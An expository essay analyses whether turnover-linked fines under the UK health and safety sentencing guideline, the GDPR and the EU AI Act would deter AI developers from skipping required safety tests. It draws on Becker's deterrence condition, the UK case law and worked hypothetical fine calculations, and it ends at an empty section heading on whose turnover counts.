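# Turnover-linked fines as a deterrent in AI safety regulation

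## What a turnover-linked fine is meant to do

A turnover-linked fine is a penalty whose starting point or upper limit depends on the offender's turnover, which is its total annual sales revenue before costs. Authorities use such fines against companies in competition law, data protection and workplace safety. The European Union's AI Act extends them to developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

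A developer can usually release such a model without asking anyone's permission. If it skipped a safety test that the law required, the authorities find out only after the release, if at all, and the usual sanction by then is a fine. Paying the fine does not undo the release. The fine is meant to influence managers earlier, when they are deciding whether to run the test, and it works only if the amount they might have to pay for skipping it is large enough to change their decision.

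### Permission first, or punishment later

Rules of this kind make up an enforcement-only regime, in which a company needs no approval to act but the state can punish it afterwards for breaking its duties. Most British workplaces operate under one. A warehouse owner does not apply to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, before putting up taller racking. If the racking is dangerous, an inspector may find out on a visit or after a collapse, and a prosecution may follow, even if nobody was hurt. *Health and safety offences, corporate manslaughter and food safety and hygiene offences* (2014), a consultation paper from the Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for criminal courts in England and Wales, covers offences in which the employer only exposed people to a risk. The only sentence available for a guilty organisation is a fine.

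Under a permissioning regime, a company must obtain a regulator's consent, such as a licence, before it may act. British nuclear sites work this way. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can set a hold point in an operator's work, which ONR guidance says the operator may pass only with the regulator's formal consent. ONR says some non-nuclear work on the same sites also needs permission, including work at sites subject to the rules on major accident hazards. Such a regime still has fines, but the regulator relies on them less because it can stop a dangerous step by withholding consent.

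### A duty without a checklist

How much an enforcement-only regime relies on the fine also depends on how precisely the law defines the duty. A speed limit leaves little to argue about, but the general duties in Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 are far more open, requiring employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had defined that phrase in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. It held that a mine owner may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

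HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide mainly for the regulator's new staff, illustrates the test with two extremes. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same standard.) Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but it obviously would not be if the money prevented an explosion capable of killing 150 people. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even when its cost exceeds its benefit in a standard cost-benefit analysis, and the larger the risk, the wider that gap may be.

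There is no formula for cases between the extremes. Inspectors mostly compare a company's precautions with recognised good practice, which HSE decides in discussion with employers, unions and others. A new technology may have no recognised good practice, in which case inspectors and the company weigh the risk against the cost from first principles. An AI developer under a duty of this kind would probably often be in that position. A rival's more thorough testing would not prove that the developer had broken the duty, since HSE does not treat a high standard as compulsory merely because a few firms have adopted it. An accident would not prove it either, because one can still happen after a company has reduced the risk as far as the law requires.

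Section 40 of the 1974 Act requires the accused to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, which helps a prosecutor once a case has reached court. But when the company is deciding how much to do, its own managers judge what is reasonably practicable. They know more than any inspector about the product and the cost of a delay, and they have a commercial interest in the answer. Conscience, reputation and the fear of lawsuits may restrain them, but the regime itself relies on the prospect of a penalty, and a vague duty makes it easy for them to persuade themselves that the cheaper reading is correct.

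### The deterrence condition

The standard way to work out how large the penalty must be comes from economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of his 1968 paper. Becker set aside theories of criminal character and treated offending as an ordinary choice. On his account, people offend when they expect more utility from it than from using their time and resources in other ways.

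Write G for the gain from breach, F for the fine, and p for the probability that the company ends up paying it. A company that breaks the rule keeps G with probability 1 − p and is left with G − F with probability p. If it cares only about the average result, the breach is worth G − pF to it, against zero for complying. So it complies when

p × F ≥ G

The left-hand side is the expected penalty. The gain on the right is everything the developer gets by not meeting its duty, including saved costs, saved time and a stronger market position. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, use the same condition and also count the money saved by skipping a precaution as a gain.

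Suppose a developer with a turnover of £1 billion can save £10 million by releasing a model without a required round of tests, and has a one in four chance of being caught and fined. The fine must exceed £40 million, or 4% of turnover, to make compliance more profitable. If a court took away only the £10 million saved, such companies would still be £7.5 million ahead on average. Now suppose the early release also wins customers worth £90 million. The total gain is then £100 million, so the fine must exceed £400 million, or 40% of turnover, even though the company's turnover and the tests it skipped are the same.

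The condition assumes a company that is neutral towards risk. For such a company, doubling the chance of punishment deters exactly as much as doubling the fine. Becker observed that people with experience of the courts tend to think the chance of punishment matters more, which in his model would mean that offenders like risk. Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013), in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, consider neutrality the natural assumption for companies and their managers. It is a reasonable starting assumption for a large developer, but less obviously right for a start-up whose survival depends on one model.

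A legislator may want to deter only those breaches that do more harm than good. For that purpose, Polinsky and Shavell derive an ideal fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of punishment. If a release would cause £50 million of harm and one offender in four pays, the fine should be £200 million. They add that an offender cannot pay more than it owns, so when the ideal fine exceeds the offender's assets, deterrence falls short whatever fine the statute sets.

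### Why legislators use turnover anyway

Turnover appears in neither formula. Becker himself concluded that fines should depend on the total harm done and not directly on the offender's income. He was disagreeing with Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who had worked out much of this theory in the eighteenth century. Bentham called a fixed sum "in the highest degree unequal" as a punishment and wanted each offence to cost a set share of the offender's fortune.

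The fines that British courts used to impose illustrate the case for Bentham's view. The Sentencing Council's 2015 response to its consultation describes two companies whose breaches had caused deaths and whose culpability it considered broadly comparable. One, with a turnover of about £350 million, paid £175,000, or 0.05% of turnover, while the other, with a turnover of about £1 million, paid £70,000 in all, or 7%. The Council wanted fines with enough economic impact to make managers and shareholders understand the need to comply, and linking fines to turnover lets a single rule do that for firms of very different sizes. On Becker's logic, the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because £175,000 deters a company of any size if it stands to gain little enough from the breach. But a larger company will often have more to gain from skimping on a precaution, and its board may barely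 notice a fine that small.

The other reasons are practical. In its consultation, the Sentencing Council chose turnover because a judge can find it in the accounts or annual report, and because companies can manipulate it less easily than other accounting measures. Competition authorities also base fines on turnover. *Penalising on the basis of the severity of the offence* (Katsoulacos, Motchenkova and Ulph, 2017) compares five possible bases for fining a cartel, a group of firms that agree to keep prices up. Turnover is public, but to work out the illegal gain an authority needs to know the firms' costs and estimate the prices and quantities there would have been without collusion, which nobody can observe. The paper ranks fines on revenue best of the five for ease of use and predictability, and worst for their effect on welfare.

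Authorities rarely attempt the harder calculation of illegal gains, even where the law lets them base penalties on it. Nine of the 17 jurisdictions in a 2008 survey by the International Competition Network, an association of competition authorities, explicitly allowed penalties based on illegal gains. Katsoulacos and colleagues learned that the United States had only ever imposed one such penalty. The calculation would be even harder for an AI developer, because a court would have to estimate what the company would have earned if it had released the same model some months later, allowing for what its rivals would have done in the meantime.

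### What turnover leaves out

Turnover is convenient to use, but it measures neither the harm a company risked nor the gain it made. The Electrical Contractors' Association told the Sentencing Council that a firm in its trade with £10 million of turnover might make £100,000 of profit, so a single fine could take a whole year's earnings. Bageri and colleagues make the same objection to cartel fines: two firms can make the same illegal profit and face very different penalties because one works on thin margins. When the fine or its cap is based on total turnover, it is also higher for a firm with sales in many other markets than for a specialist. In a summary of their findings, Bageri and colleagues report penalties differing by a factor of 20 between firms that should have paid the same. Among AI developers, Google's advertising sales would count towards its turnover, while a company that sells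 only AI models has no other business to count.

The case for basing cartel fines on turnover carries over badly to a developer that skips a safety test. The general view in the 2008 survey was that sales in the affected market are a good proxy for both the illegal gain and the damage to consumers. That is plausible for a cartel, which makes its money by overcharging on those sales. The developer mostly gains time, which may pay off as market share several years later, while the fine is usually based on last year's turnover. Sales are also a poor proxy for the harm, because the people at risk may never have bought anything from the company.

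The Sentencing Council answered that turnover should only be the starting point for the calculation. Parliament's Justice Committee called turnover "something of a blunt instrument" but accepted it because judges could adjust the result. Judges look at the company's profit margin and normally add any quantifiable economic benefit from the offence, so that it is not "cheaper to offend than to take the appropriate precautions". HSE and the Food Standards Agency objected that the draft gave courts no means of quantifying that benefit. The Council then let courts use regulators' information about the general costs of operating within the law. Courts might be able to use this information to estimate what a company saved by skipping a test, but it would be little help in estimating what the company gained by reaching the market three months early.

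Adding the gain to the fine once would not satisfy Becker's condition, even if the court estimated the gain perfectly. In the first version of the example above, the court would add £10 million for the gain, but the rest of the fine would still have to come to £30 million because three offenders in four pay nothing.

### A starting point or a cap

Turnover can be used to set a fine's starting point or its maximum, and the choice matters for deterrence. Under the UK guideline, turnover helps set the starting point. The judge places the company in a size band, finds the figure for the seriousness of the offence, and then adjusts it up or down, outside the suggested range if necessary. The AI Act uses turnover to set the maximum. Article 101 limits fines on providers of general-purpose AI models to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. The European Commission decides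 the fine within that limit, taking into account the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Article 99 limits fines for other breaches in the same way, with a higher percentage for prohibited uses of AI. EU cartel law uses turnover for both purposes. The Commission starts from a share of the company's sales in the affected market, up to 30%, and cannot fine the company more than 10% of its worldwide turnover.

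The cap on a fine does not have to depend on turnover. In American cartel cases, as Bageri and colleagues describe them, the cap is the greatest of $100 million, twice the offenders' gain and twice the victims' loss. This lets the maximum fine rise with the gain or loss, but someone has to calculate those amounts.

With the turnover cap in place of F, Becker's condition can show that a law's maximum fine is too low to deter a developer, but not that the regulator will impose fines high enough to do so. Under a 3% cap, the developer with £1 billion of turnover would face a fine of at most £30 million, and with a one in four chance of paying, its expected penalty could not exceed £7.5 million. That is less than the £10 million it saves by skipping the tests, so the fine alone cannot deter it, however strict the regulator. Under a 5% cap, the expected penalty could reach £12.5 million, which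 is more than the saving, but only if the regulator were willing to fine at or near the maximum.

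## Calculating a fine under the UK guideline

A British court that convicts a company under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 may fine it any amount. Since 1 February 2016, judges in England and Wales have set these fines using a nine-step guideline that the Sentencing Council published in November 2015. For health and safety offences by organisations, the guideline's range runs from £50 to £10 million, though judges may go higher for the biggest companies.

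Judges must follow the guideline unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice, but only for the offences it lists. These are breaches of an employer's general duties to workers and the public, breaches of health and safety regulations, corporate manslaughter, and food safety and hygiene offences. None of them was written for AI, so for the drafter of an AI safety law the guideline is a model to copy. Courts do sometimes borrow from it. In Gough Square Chambers' *Sentencing VLOs* (2025), the barrister Ian Thomas notes that they may apply its general framework to food offences outside its scope. (A VLO is a "very large organisation", one whose turnover very greatly exceeds £50 million.)

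### Culpability and harm

At step one the judge ignores the company's finances and looks only at what it did. Culpability comes first, and it has four levels:

- **Very high:** the company broke the law deliberately or showed "flagrant disregard" for it.
- **High:** it fell far short of the proper standard, for instance by ignoring concerns that employees raised, leaving out measures that are standard in its industry, or changing nothing after an earlier incident.
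- **Medium:** it had safety systems but did not follow them well enough.
- **Low:** it did not fall far short, perhaps because it made significant efforts that proved inadequate, or because nothing had warned it of the risk.

The judge then assesses harm, which at this stage means the harm the company risked, whether or not anyone was hurt. An AI law would also need to count risked harm if courts are to fine a developer for releasing a dangerous model that, by luck, injured nobody.

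A grid combines the seriousness of the possible harm with its likelihood to give a harm category from 1 (worst) to 4.

| Likelihood | Level A: death, lifelong dependence on care, or a much shorter life | Level B: substantial long-term impairment, or a permanent condition | Level C: anything less |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 3 | 4 | 4 |

This resembles an expected-harm calculation but is much coarser. The guideline attaches no probabilities to "high", "medium" and "low", so one chance in 50 and one in a million could both count as low. The scale of seriousness also stops at death, so a breach that could kill one person and a breach that could kill 10,000 both start at level A.

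Even a risk of death falls in category 3 if the likelihood of harm is low. In *Whirlpool UK Appliances Ltd v R* (2017), a self-employed contractor was working on fire alarms from a raised platform in a factory near Bristol when a maintenance worker started an overhead conveyor. A hanging basket knocked the platform over, and the contractor died ten days later. The company had a permit system and had discussed the job with the contractor two days earlier, and few people were in the building. The trial judge found a low likelihood of harm and chose category 3, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

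The judge then considers whether the company exposed a number of people to the risk and whether its breach was a significant cause of actual harm. If either factor applies, the judge must consider moving up a harm category or substantially up the range of fines within the same category. In *Regina v Nestle UK*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 2021, an unguarded roller in a chocolate factory had trapped a worker's arm and could have trapped his colleagues'. Both factors applied, and the sentencing judge kept the offence in harm category 3 but raised the starting point from £300,000 to £500,000.

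### The turnover tables

Turnover comes in at step two. The guideline has four tables, for micro organisations (turnover up to £2 million), small ones (£2 million to £10 million), medium ones (£10 million to £50 million) and large ones (£50 million and over). Each gives a starting point and a range for every combination of culpability and harm. These are the starting points for a large organisation:

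| Culpability | Harm category 1 | Harm category 2 | Harm category 3 | Harm category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | £4,000,000 | £2,000,000 | £1,000,000 | £500,000 |
| High | £2,400,000 | £1,100,000 | £540,000 | £240,000 |
| Medium | £1,300,000 | £600,000 | £300,000 | £130,000 |
| Low | £300,000 | £100,000 | £35,000 | £10,000 |

The range around the top figure runs from £2.6 million to £10 million. Moving from low to high culpability multiplies the starting point by between 8 and 24, depending on the harm category. A written warning that managers read and overruled could move an AI developer from low to high. Managers might respond by discouraging written warnings, although skipping tests that the rest of the industry runs also counts towards high culpability.

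Each starting point is a fixed sum for a whole band of turnover, so it shrinks as a share of turnover as a company grows within the band. The top starting point of £4 million is 8% of turnover for a company with sales of £50 million, 0.8% for one with £500 million and about 0.013% for one with £30 billion. For the worst offences, the starting point jumps from £1.6 million to £4 million when turnover crosses the £50 million line. HSE asked in a later consultation whether judges could reduce such jumps by adjusting for a company's position within its band. The Council replied that another formal adjustment at step two would overcomplicate the guidelines, and that steps three and four were enough.

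The smallest organisations face starting fines that are a much larger share of their turnover. A micro organisation with £2 million of turnover starts at £250,000, or 12.5%, for the same offence that costs the £30 billion company 0.013%. Officials at the Sentencing Council acknowledged the imbalance in a paper for its July 2015 meeting and attributed it partly to a principle carried over from earlier guidance that a fine for an offence causing death should seldom be less than £100,000.

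The judge then adjusts the starting point for the circumstances of the offence and the company's record. Recent relevant convictions are likely to raise the fine substantially. Cutting costs at the expense of safety, concealing illegal activity, falsifying documents and avoiding a licence to escape scrutiny also raise it. A good safety record, prompt remedies and unusual co-operation lower it. Self-reporting also lowers it, and the notes in the Sentencing Council's online version specifically mention offences that might otherwise have gone undetected. Self-reporting matters for an AI regulator, which may have no other way of learning that a developer skipped a test.

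### Adjusting for profit and gain

At steps three and four, the judge must "step back" and check the figure against the company's overall means. The company should supply three years of accounts, and if it does not, the judge may infer that it can pay any fine. The Sentencing Council accepts that in some bad cases the fine may put the company out of business.

A judge may lower the fine if the offender's profit margin is thin, or raise it if the margin is large. In *Whirlpool* the Court of Appeal contrasted a business trading on "wafer-thin margins" with a professional firm whose partners share out a large part of its turnover. It added that a company with a run of losses is likely to be treated differently from one with steady profits, and that very high directors' pay relative to turnover is likely to raise the penalty. At step four the judge considers the fine's effect on staff, customers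 and the local economy, but ignores its effect on shareholders and directors. A developer whose models run inside other companies' products could argue that the fine would harm those customers. Public and charitable bodies normally receive a substantial reduction if the fine would significantly harm their services.

At step three, the judge also adds the company's quantifiable gain, so that offending is not the cheaper option. Discounts at later steps can undo this. Step five allows a discount for helping prosecutors, and step six allows one for pleading guilty, normally a third if the plea comes early. Suppose a company saved £10 million by breaking the rules and the judge adds that to a fine of £4 million. A one-third discount reduces the £14 million total to about £9.3 million, less than the company saved. To prevent that, the judge would have to set the figure before the discount at £15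 million or more. A legislator copying the guideline could avoid the problem by adding the gain after the discounts.

The last three steps rarely change the basic amount. At step seven, the judge considers compensation and can order the company to put right what it did wrong. At step eight, the judge checks the total if there are several offences, and at step nine, the judge gives reasons.

### Very large organisations

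The 2016 text had only one sentence on the biggest companies, which said that where turnover "very greatly exceeds" £50 million, "it may be necessary to move outside the suggested range". It gave no further table or threshold, so judges have had to rely on a handful of appeals for guidance.

The leading case, *Thames Water* (2015), concerns a similar guideline for environmental offences. The company, which had a turnover of £1.9 billion, had failed to deal properly with blocked pumps, and untreated sewage overflowed into a brook in the North Wessex Downs. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Court of Appeal supports major increases in environmental fines* (2015), the trial judge multiplied the figures for a large organisation by five, reached a starting point of £300,000 and imposed a fine of £250,000. The Court of Appeal rejected the multiplication as "mechanistic" but upheld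 the fine, and said it would have upheld a very substantially higher one. It suggested that the right fine for a deliberate offence in the most serious category of harm might be as much as 100% of the company's pre-tax profit for the year, even if that exceeded £100 million.

Lawyers often cite that remark as proof that the courts can be severe. Another law firm, Kingsley Napley (2015), puts Thames Water's profit at £346 million, so the fine the court upheld was about 0.07% of profit, or roughly six hours' worth. The offence was negligent and the harm minor, so the court did not have to decide the kind of case its remark described.

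In the later appeals, judges roughly doubled the figure for very large companies. *Tata Steel* (2017) concerned two incidents in which unguarded machinery severed employees' fingers. The company's turnover was about £4 billion, 80 times the threshold for a large organisation. The judge therefore moved the offence up one harm category, which raised the starting point from £1.1 million to £2.4 million. The Court of Appeal approved the move but reduced the total fine for the two offences from £1.985 million to £1.5 million, as the New Law Journal reported in *R (Health and Safety Executive) v Tata Steel UK Ltd* (2017).

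In *Whirlpool*, the Court of Appeal started at £35,000 for low culpability and harm category 3. It raised this to £250,000 because a contractor had died, then to £500,000 because the company's turnover was about £700 million. It reduced the figure to £450,000 for mitigation and to £300,000 for the guilty plea. The trial judge had imposed £700,000, which the Court of Appeal called "manifestly excessive". In *Nestle*, the judge doubled £500,000 to £1 million to reflect a turnover of £1.6 billion and an earlier conviction over a fatal accident, then took off £200,000 for mitigation and a fifth of the remainder for a late guilty plea.

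Thomas also cites a magistrates' court case in which a Birmingham judge fined Tesco £7.5 million in 2021 for placing unsafe food on the market.

| Case | Turnover | Fine | Fine as share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thames Water (2015) | £1.9 billion | £250,000 | 0.013% |
| Tata Steel (2017), two offences | about £4 billion | £1.5 million | 0.038% |
| Whirlpool (2017) | about £710 million | £300,000 | 0.042% |
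| Nestlé (2021) | about £1.6 billion | £640,000 | 0.040% |
| Tesco (2021) | about £50 billion | £7.5 million | 0.015% |

These offences differed in seriousness, and none of the four that reached the Court of Appeal combined a deliberate breach with the worst category of harm. The table therefore does not show the largest fine a court would impose. But it suggests that turnover has had little effect on fines once a company's turnover is far above £50 million.

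In *Places for People* (2021), the Court of Appeal restated the principles for fining very large organisations. The offender was a not-for-profit housing provider that had exposed workers to vibrating tools over five years, and its average turnover of £298 million put it "squarely" among the very large. Green and Mallon (2021) summarise the decision in *Sentencing very large organisations*. No precise turnover makes an organisation very large, though in most cases it will be obvious whether one is. The starting points and ranges in the tables do not apply to such an organisation, so the judge returns to the general principles of sentencing, with particular attention to the offender's means. In practice the judge still takes the figures for a large organisation and raises them until the fine is a proportionate punishment, without extrapolating mechanically. The court treated the housing provider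 like a charity and increased the reduction at step four from £350,000 to £550,000, as its barrister's chambers, 2 Hare Court (2021), reported.

### The 2025 wording and the "blunt instrument" objection

The Environment Agency, which prosecutes polluters, told the Council that courts needed more of this guidance in the guideline itself. Under new wording that took effect on 1 June 2025, "courts should consider fines outside the range for large companies" where a company's turnover very greatly exceeds the threshold. The amended text also includes the main points from the appeals, such as the absence of a fixed threshold and the warning against mathematical formulas.

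The change from "may be necessary" to "should consider" mildly encourages higher fines, though less than the regulators wanted. The Sentencing Council's *Miscellaneous amendments to sentencing guidelines* (2025) reports that in the consultation the Environment Agency and HSE both asked for wording about fines "exceeding" those for large companies, but the Council chose "outside". The Agency pointed out that a £5 million fine affects a company with £200 million of turnover far more than one with £4 billion. Thomas, of Gough Square Chambers, thinks the new text will make it easier for courts to justify significantly higher fines, but he expects any upward trend to be hard to identify because each sentence depends so much on its facts.

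In the same consultation, the Health and Safety Lawyers' Association repeated the Justice Committee's description of turnover as a "blunt instrument", and added that courts often do not use the flexibility that is supposed to make up for it. The Council answered that most of the respondents' valid points "are already covered if courts follow all of the steps".

The Council's answer accurately describes the guideline, which does let a judge correct for everything that turnover leaves out, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what judges will do. In *Whirlpool* the trial judge did not expressly consider step three, although the company had just reported a loss of £165 million, and the Court of Appeal had to do it for him. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland asked solicitors and barristers in the field, and found that approaches to very large organisations differed considerably between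 courts and between judges.

The obvious remedy, which the judge in the Tesco case suggested, is a fifth table for very large companies. Thomas objects that this would require a fixed line between large and very large companies and make the guideline less flexible. His objection has some force if the aim is a fair sentence in each case, but deterrence requires a company to foresee a large fine while it is still deciding what to do. Lawyers advising a very large company today can tell its board that the law sets no limit on the fine, but the fines they can cite are a few hundredths of one per cent of turnover.

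### An AI developer with £30 billion of turnover

Suppose Parliament applied the guideline to AI safety offences. A hypothetical developer with £30 billion of turnover is about to release a model. Its staff warn that the model has a small chance of helping someone cause mass death, and they ask for further tests. Managers ignore the warning and release the model. Nobody is hurt, but an employee tells the regulator, and the company pleads guilty at once.

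Ignoring employees' concerns is listed as an example of high culpability. The risk of death is level A harm, but its likelihood is low, so the offence begins in harm category 3, with a starting point of £540,000. The judge then considers how many people were exposed. One judge might move up a category, to £1.1 million. A sterner judge might follow *Whirlpool*, where the Court of Appeal treated a death as a reason to go to the top of the next category's range, and choose £2.9 million. To account for the company's size, the first judge could do what the judge in *Tata Steel* did with the same starting point, and the second could double the figure. The company's cost-cutting and its clean record are assumed to cancel out.

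| Stage | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| High culpability, harm category 3 | £540,000 | £540,000 |
| Number of people exposed | £1.1 million | £2.9 million |
| Size of the company | £2.4 million | £5.8 million |
| One-third discount for an early plea | £1.6 million | £3.9 million |

A company with £30 billion of turnover takes in about £3.4 million an hour, so its revenue would cover the lower fine in half an hour and the higher one in a little over an hour. If prosecutors proved that the managers knew they were breaking the law, culpability would be very high, and the sterner judge's method would give £10.5 million before the discount, or 0.035% of turnover.

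The harm grid accounts for part of this. If a second company, equally culpable and just over the £50 million threshold, had unsafe scaffolding that was highly likely to kill one worker, its offence would be in category 1 from the outset, with a starting point of £2.4 million. If the developer's model had one chance in 1,000 of causing 100,000 deaths, the expected toll would be 100 deaths, against at most one for the scaffolding. Yet the developer's starting point would be only £1.1 million, even after a one-category increase for the number of people exposed. The grid works tolerably well for factories, where accidents rarely kill more than a few people and a low likelihood does mean a smaller problem, but it ranks unlikely catastrophes below likely single deaths. A version for AI would need levels of seriousness above a single death, or rough probabilities that a court could weigh against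 the number of lives at stake.

Adding the developer's gain could change the result more than any other step. If the regulator could show that skipping the tests saved £50 million, the judge would normally add that sum, which would then make up almost all of the fine. The judge would probably not count any gain from reaching the market early, because it is hard to estimate.

The judge could legally impose a much larger fine. There is no cap, the tables do not bind the judge when the offender is a very large organisation, and sentencing law allows courts to consider harm that an offence might foreseeably have caused. In *R v Sellafield Limited* (2014), the Court of Appeal told judges to examine turnover and profitability closely whenever turnover exceeds £1 billion. If the developer has a 20% profit margin, its annual profit is £6 billion, and the *Thames Water* remark would in principle support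 a fine of that size.

But the remark concerned deliberate offences in the worst category of harm. On the health and safety grid, a low-likelihood risk of death starts in category 3, and the number of people exposed normally raises it only to category 2. For less serious categories, the Court of Appeal had in mind fines that might, in appropriate cases, reach millions of pounds. A fine of hundreds of millions for a risk that never materialised would go far beyond any of the cases above, and the company would certainly appeal. In *Tata Steel*, *Whirlpool* and *Places for People*, the companies that appealed all got a better result.

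If the risk materialised, prosecutors might charge the developer with corporate manslaughter. The guideline suggests fines of up to £20 million for that offence, which is still less than 0.07% of the developer's turnover.

### The same developer making a loss

Now suppose that the developer has the same turnover but lost £5 billion last year because it spent more on computing and research than it earned. Steps one and two give the same figures as before, since the tables don't take profit into account. At step three, however, the company can argue for a reduction, and the *Thames Water* yardstick of 100% of profit gives a figure of zero because the company made no profit.

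The company would probably not get its reduction. Whirlpool's loss did not help it, because the Court of Appeal attributed the loss to two exceptional items and noted that the company had more than £550 million of assets and had not cut its directors' pay. Green and Mallon explain that Tata Steel UK was also losing money, but the court refused to lower its fine because its parent company was supporting it. An AI developer's losses may be neither exceptional nor covered by a parent, so neither case fits exactly. But if the developer has raised billions in cash from investors, a judge would have little reason to think it could not afford £4 million.

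The company's loss matters more when the judge wants to impose a higher fine. If the company were profitable, the judge could start from a share of its profit. Because it isn't, the judge would have to find another measure, such as assets, cash in the bank or turnover itself, and the *Thames Water* remark gives no guidance on what share of these would be right. A drafter who wants to use the profit measure in AI regulation should therefore specify what replaces it when a company makes no profit.

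It is harder to impose a large fine on a company that has barely begun to sell anything. A start-up with £1 million of turnover is a micro organisation, so its starting point for high culpability and harm category 2 is £54,000, even if it has raised billions from investors and its model is as dangerous as the one above. The judge could raise the fine at step three after looking at the company's balance sheet, but even a fine of £5.4 million would be 100 times the starting point.

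The fine can also depend on which company is prosecuted. In *NPS London* (2019), the trial judge put a company with about £6 million of turnover in the large band because of its parent organisations' resources. The Court of Appeal held that only the offender's own turnover determines its band, though a parent's money can count later, when the judge considers what the offender can afford. If a small British subsidiary of a foreign AI developer broke the law, the judge would start from the subsidiary's turnover, not the group's.

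## Calculating a fine under the GDPR and the EU AI Act

EU law would treat that small British subsidiary differently. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole corporate group. Fines can also grow with the company, because the maximum is a percentage of turnover and the starting point for calculating a fine is a share of that maximum. National data protection authorities have enforced the GDPR since May 2018. The AI Act takes much of its system of fines from the GDPR, but Article 101, which covers developers of general-purpose AI models, differs in several ways that affect deterrence.

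### The GDPR's two caps

Article 83 of the GDPR sets a lower and a higher cap on fines. The lower cap is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and applies to breaches of organisational duties such as keeping data secure. The higher cap is €20 million or 4%, and applies to breaches of the basic principles of lawful processing, breaches of people's rights over their own data, and disobeying an authority's order. In both cases the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. There is no minimum fine. If a company breaks several rules through the same or linked operations, the total fine cannot exceed the cap for the most serious breach.

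Every fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Article 83 lists the factors that authorities must consider, including the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, intent, previous breaches, and any financial benefit gained or loss avoided. It does not weight these factors, so two authorities could apply the same list and reach very different figures. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) set out a common five-step method that harmonises the starting points, but not the final amounts.

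### The Board's five steps

The authority first decides which conduct it is punishing and whether linked breaches share one maximum fine. It then sets a starting amount based on how serious the breach was.

| Seriousness | Starting amount as share of the cap | For a large company under the 4% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–10% | up to 0.4% of turnover |
| Medium | 10–20% | 0.4–0.8% of turnover |
| High | 20–100% | 0.8–4% of turnover |

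Two of the Board's hypothetical cases would apply easily to AI. In one, a telephone company passes its customers' numbers to marketers. The authority treats the breach as intentional because the company ignored its own data protection officer's advice, and rates the seriousness as high. In the other, a hospital fails to update its staff's access rights, and employees look at patient files that should have been closed to them. The hospital can show only 16 such instances, but the authority also considers the 20,000 files that staff could have opened, and rates the seriousness as medium. Potential harm therefore counts, as it does under the UK guideline, but no grid automatically moves an unlikely disaster into a lower category.

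Companies with less than €500 million of turnover all face the same fixed caps, so the Board lets authorities scale down the starting amount for them.

| Turnover | Share of the starting amount that remains |
|---|---|
| Up to €2 million | 0.2–0.4% |
| €2 million to €10 million | 0.3–2% |
| €10 million to €50 million | 1.5–10% |
| €50 million to €100 million | 8–20% |
| €100 million to €250 million | 15–50% |
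| €250 million to €500 million | 40–100% |
| Over €500 million | 100% |

Neighbouring ranges overlap, so an authority can avoid the sort of jump that occurs in UK starting points at £50 million. It might reduce the starting amount to 9% of its original value for a company just below €50 million and for one just above it.

The reduction is very steep for a start-up. In the Board's example, a dating app with €500,000 of turnover sells its users' sensitive data. The infringement is of high seriousness, so the starting amount is between €4 million and €20 million, which the authority reduces to 0.25% of that figure, or €10,000 to €50,000. An AI developer with the same revenue and billions of euros from investors would fall into the same row of the table. The authority does not have to apply the reduction and can fine up to €20 million, but it would have to set the table aside to do so.

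At the third step, the authority considers the company's record and its behaviour after the breach. Previous breaches can raise the fine, but a clean record does not lower it, because the Board regards compliance as the norm. Ordinary co-operation is neutral for the same reason. A company that reports its own breach may get a reduction, unless the law already required the report. A legislator who copied this method and made incident reporting compulsory would therefore remove the reduction for reporting.

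Financial gain also counts as an aggravating factor at the third step. In one of the Board's examples, a credit rating agency illegally charges people for access to their own data, and the authority raises the fine from €100,000 to €130,000 to counterbalance the profit. In another, a company sells a marketing database without people's consent, and the authority raises the fine from €150,000 to €200,000. The Board warns that these increases are not precedents. Neither example gives the amount the company gained, so we cannot tell whether the increase cancelled it. A British judge who can quantify the gain normally adds all of it to the fine.

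In the fourth step, the authority checks the result against the cap. In the fifth, it considers whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and may still change it. A company that claims it cannot pay must supply five years of financial data, plus projections, and prove that the fine would endanger its survival and make its assets lose all or most of their value. A loss-making AI developer that investors are still willing to fund would rarely meet that test.

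The authority can also raise the fine at this stage. The Board accepts that deterrence depends on how likely a fine is as well as its size, and says a "deterrence multiplier" can sometimes be justified. The guidelines come closest here to Becker's condition, under which the fine must rise as the chance of paying it falls. But the Board leaves the size of the multiplier to each authority and does not tie it to any estimate of that chance.

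### A hotel chain with €2 billion of turnover

The Board illustrates the first part of the calculation with a hotel chain with a turnover of €2 billion. The chain has broken Article 12, which governs how companies inform people about their data and handle their requests. The higher cap applies, so the maximum is 4% of turnover, or €80 million. The authority rates the breach as medium, which gives a range of €8 million to €16 million, and picks €12 million. That is 15% of the cap and 0.6% of turnover.

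The Board's example ends there. To complete the calculation, suppose the chain saved €5 million by understaffing the office that answers requests, and the authority raises the fine by 30%, as in the credit rating case. The fine would then be €15.6 million, far below the cap.

If the authority catches and fines only one such company in five, the expected penalty is about €3.1 million, which is less than the €5 million saved. The fine would have to exceed €25 million to make compliance cheaper, which would require a multiplier of just over 1.6. The cap allows this. If the authority fined only one company in 20, the fine would have to exceed €100 million, which no multiplier could lawfully produce.

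### Whose turnover counts

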